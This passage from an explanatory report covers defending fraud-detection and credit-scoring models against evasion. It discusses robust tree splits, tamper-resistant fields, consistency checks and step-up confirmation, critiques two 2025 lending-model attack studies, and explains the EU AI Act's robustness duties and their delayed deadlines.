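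*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) changes how the trees grow instead of altering the training data. A tree normally picks the threshold with the largest gain, or fall in impurity. One common measure is Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of frauds in a group. It is zero when a group is all fraud or all genuine.

Suppose a tree must separate six payments. Four are genuine, for $20, $40, $60 and $190, and two are fraudulent, for $210 and $230. The thief can easily lower an amount by up to $50. Before any split, *p* is one third and the impurity is 0.444.

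| Threshold | Gain without attack | Gain in the worst case | Correct without attack | Correct in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.444 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| $125 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

Ordinary training sets the threshold at $200, which separates the payments perfectly. But the thief can cut the two frauds to $160 and $180, which puts all six payments below the threshold. Robust training sets it at $125, which neither fraud can get below, but the tree then flags a customer's genuine $190 payment. In the six-point illustration by Chen and colleagues, the attack likewise reduces accuracy from 100 to 66.6 per cent at the ordinary threshold, while accuracy stays at 83.3 per cent at the robust one.

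If the thief could lower the amount by only $5, both frauds would stay above $200 and the tree could keep the better threshold. The method therefore needs a separate allowance for each field and each direction. An expert rates the burden on the attacker of raising or lowering each field as negligible, low, medium or high, and less burdensome changes get larger allowances.

If *k* records are near a threshold, each can fall on either side, which gives 2<sup>*k*</sup> combinations. The algorithm takes the records one at a time and puts each on whichever side makes the split worse. Because it doesn't try every combination, it can miss the worst case.

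The case study was detecting spam links on Twitter. Evading the best of 19 robust models cost 10.6 times as much in total as evading an ordinarily trained model. Larger allowances generally reduced accuracy and increased false alarms, and they didn't always make the model harder to evade. At the extreme, the model would ignore fields that are cheap to change, like the baseline that lost so much accuracy in Kireev and colleagues' work.

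The robust split has a drawback, particularly for payments: it considers one field at a time, so it ignores the fact that a smaller payment also lowers the daily sum. Melo and colleagues' method accounts for this but, unlike the robust split, depends on the search finding good attacks during training.

### Fields a thief can't usefully change

A defender can also choose inputs that a thief has no reason to alter. In *Detecting organized eCommerce fraud using scalable categorical clustering*, Marchal and Szyller (2019) grouped similar orders at Zalando, an online clothing retailer, because orders from one gang tend to share details. Their system compares 37 fields and counts how many differ. A thief can still weaken the match by misspelling the street, since the parcel will arrive anyway.

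One proposed defence is to have the model use only fields that a fraudster cannot change without defeating the fraud. If a thief changes one digit of a card number, the payment fails. Likewise, if a loan fraudster changes the number of the account that receives the money, the loan goes elsewhere.

A thief who can't alter a card number can still use another card. In the payment histories from Ant International, people who tried again after a refusal often switched cards. A tamper-resistant field like the card number therefore protects the bank only while replacements are scarce or expensive.

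For addresses, Marchal and Szyller suggest comparing spellings by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. "Mill Lane" and "Mil Lane" are one edit apart, but a plain comparison treats them as no more alike than "Mill Lane" and "High Street". Using edit distance takes more computing, and their system already needed about five hours to group a day's 300,000 orders.

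Grouping similar orders also flags legitimate customers. When the system flagged every order that shared a group with a known fraud, it caught about 26 per cent of frauds and flagged only 0.1 per cent of legitimate orders. But fraud was so rare that about two of every three flagged orders were legitimate. The researchers concluded that the method could help analysts decide which orders to check but shouldn't be used to cancel orders automatically. They didn't test the system with only the resistant fields, and using fewer fields might make it harder to distinguish a gang from neighbours in a block of flats.

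### Checking that the fields agree

A lender can recalculate the instalment, and a bank can compare the merchant's name with its category code. These checks cost little to run and don't require retraining the model.

Rule checks work only against attackers who ignore the rules. In the botnet and malware tests by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the rules rejected every PGD record and passed every record from the realistic attacks. The bank computes a payment's counts and sums itself, so checking them would mainly reveal software faults or an insider.

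Strict rules also reject unusual but honest records, as the mined rules did in the CaFA tests. A bank can safely refuse a record that breaks an exact formula, but if the record only breaks a pattern learned from old data, it is better to ask about it than to refuse it.

### Asking for proof in uncertain cases

Suppose, as in the first section, that a missed fraud costs 95 and refusing a genuine payment costs 5, which puts the threshold at a fraud probability of 0.05. Now let the bank ask the payer to confirm the payment in its app. Assume that this costs 1 in annoyance for each genuine customer and stops 80 per cent of frauds. The expected costs are

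$$\text{pass: } 95p, \qquad \text{ask: } (1-p) + 19p, \qquad \text{refuse: } 5(1-p) .$$

The bank should approve payments with *p* below 0.013, refuse those above 0.174 and ask about the rest. A thief now has to get *p* below 0.013 instead of 0.05 to avoid any check, which should need larger or more expensive changes. Customers whose payments fall between 0.05 and 0.174 also benefit, because the bank used to refuse those payments outright.

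Customers whose payments score between 0.013 and 0.05 are worse off, because those payments used to pass without interruption. There may be many of these customers, since most payments have low scores. The calculation also depends on how well the check works, and a thief who controls the victim's phone may be able to confirm the payment. If the check stopped only 20 per cent of frauds, the middle band would disappear and the bank would do just as well with its old threshold.

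Cancelling legitimate orders can cost online retailers more than fraud does. Marchal and Szyller cite estimates of more than $50 billion a year in online retail fraud and more than $100 billion in revenue lost by cancelling legitimate orders. The second figure comes from ClearSale, which sells fraud protection and has an interest in a high number. Still, a shop that loses a regular customer by refusing one order also loses all of that customer's later orders.

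### Two studies of lending models from December 2025

The first section describes Baviskar's gradient attacks on a default-prediction model. Baviskar also trained that network against PGD attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.05. The table gives ROC-AUC.

| Network | Without attack | Under PGD | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.735 | 0.658 | 0.077 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.743 | 0.666 | 0.077 |

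According to the paper's abstract, adversarial training recovered a substantial part of the lost performance. In these figures, however, it raised the scores with and without the attack by 0.008 each, so the attack still lowered the score by the same amount. Adversarial training improved calibration more. Under attack, the average gap between predicted and actual default rates shrank from 8 percentage points to about 3.

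The study also reports that the attack raised the portfolio's expected loss by about 5 per cent, from 15,071 to 15,841 in notional units. Expected loss is

$$\mathrm{EL} = \sum_i PD_i \times LGD_i \times EAD_i ,$$

where *PD* is the probability of default, *LGD* the share of the debt the lender would lose and *EAD* the amount owed at default. But *PD* here is the model's own prediction. Suppose a bad borrower's false entries cut the predicted probability from 0.4 to 0.1 on a $10,000 loan with an *LGD* of one half. The expected loss falls from $2,000 to $500, although the borrower is as likely to default as before. A rise of 5 per cent therefore means that the attack made borrowers look riskier on average, and it doesn't measure money lost to evasion.

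The attack, like the one in FraudBench, could push either class of borrower towards the wrong decision. The study used one small network and an unnamed credit dataset, and its rules covered each field separately.

*Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) tests whether models are easier to attack during economic stress. Baviskar used the VIX, an index of expected volatility in the US stock market, to divide Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 into calm and stressed periods. Baviskar then trained one LightGBM model on 166,027 calm-period loans and another on 100,976 stressed-period loans, and attacked 2,000 test loans from each group.

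| Measure | Calm | Stressed |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC before attack | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ROC-AUC under attack | 0.955 | 0.912 |
| Fall in accuracy, percentage points | 40.5 | 38.2 |
| Rise in expected loss | 212.5% | 197.8% |
| Defaults missed at the middle threshold, before and after | 0.9% to 2.3% | 1.6% to 5.8% |

The paper's main result is that ROC-AUC fell 1.97 times as much in the stressed periods. Measured by accuracy and expected loss, the damage was slightly smaller in those periods. The paper also reports a nearly threefold difference in the rise in missed defaults, but each test set had only about 350 defaults, so the difference is between roughly 5 extra missed defaults and 15.

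A larger problem is the perfect score before the attack. Nobody can predict default perfectly from a loan application, and the loan models in earlier sections were right about two thirds of the time. Baviskar attributes the score to how easily the chosen features separate the two classes. Lending Club's public files include columns, such as sums recovered after a default, that reveal the outcome and that applicants couldn't alter.

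The attack was also poorly suited to tree models. It estimated each slope by changing a field by 0.0001, which rarely crosses a cut point, so most of the estimated slopes would be zero. This study is therefore weak evidence that economic stress itself makes a model easier to evade. Repeating a robustness test when the economy changes is still sensible, because the mix of applicants and the lender's cut-off may both have moved.

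### What EU law requires, and from when

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their safeguards must address attacks that include adversarial examples. The article doesn't set a maximum evasion rate or specify which attacks to test, so providers have to justify their own choices. The recitals of the EU's 2026 amendment also list "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address.

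Annex III of the Act classes as high-risk any system intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score. The recitals say such a score can discriminate and can decide a person's access to money and to services such as housing and electricity. The same entry excepts systems for detecting financial fraud, as a Bank of Finland presentation sets out. The recital on fraud detection says these systems shouldn't count as high-risk but gives no detailed reason. The entry covers only natural persons, so a model that scores companies falls outside it.

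According to Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*, a legal commentary, the exception applies when fraud detection is a system's main intended purpose. A lender that uses one score both to spot forged applications and to price loans therefore shouldn't assume the exception covers that score.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the amendment entered into force on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring. High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The European Union attributes the delay to late standards and late appointments of national authorities.

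A credit model already in lawful use before the new requirements apply can stay in use without meeting them unless its design later changes significantly, in which case all of them apply. The recital doesn't address whether adversarial retraining counts as a significant design change, so a lender that plans to harden an old model has a reason to settle the question before December 2027.
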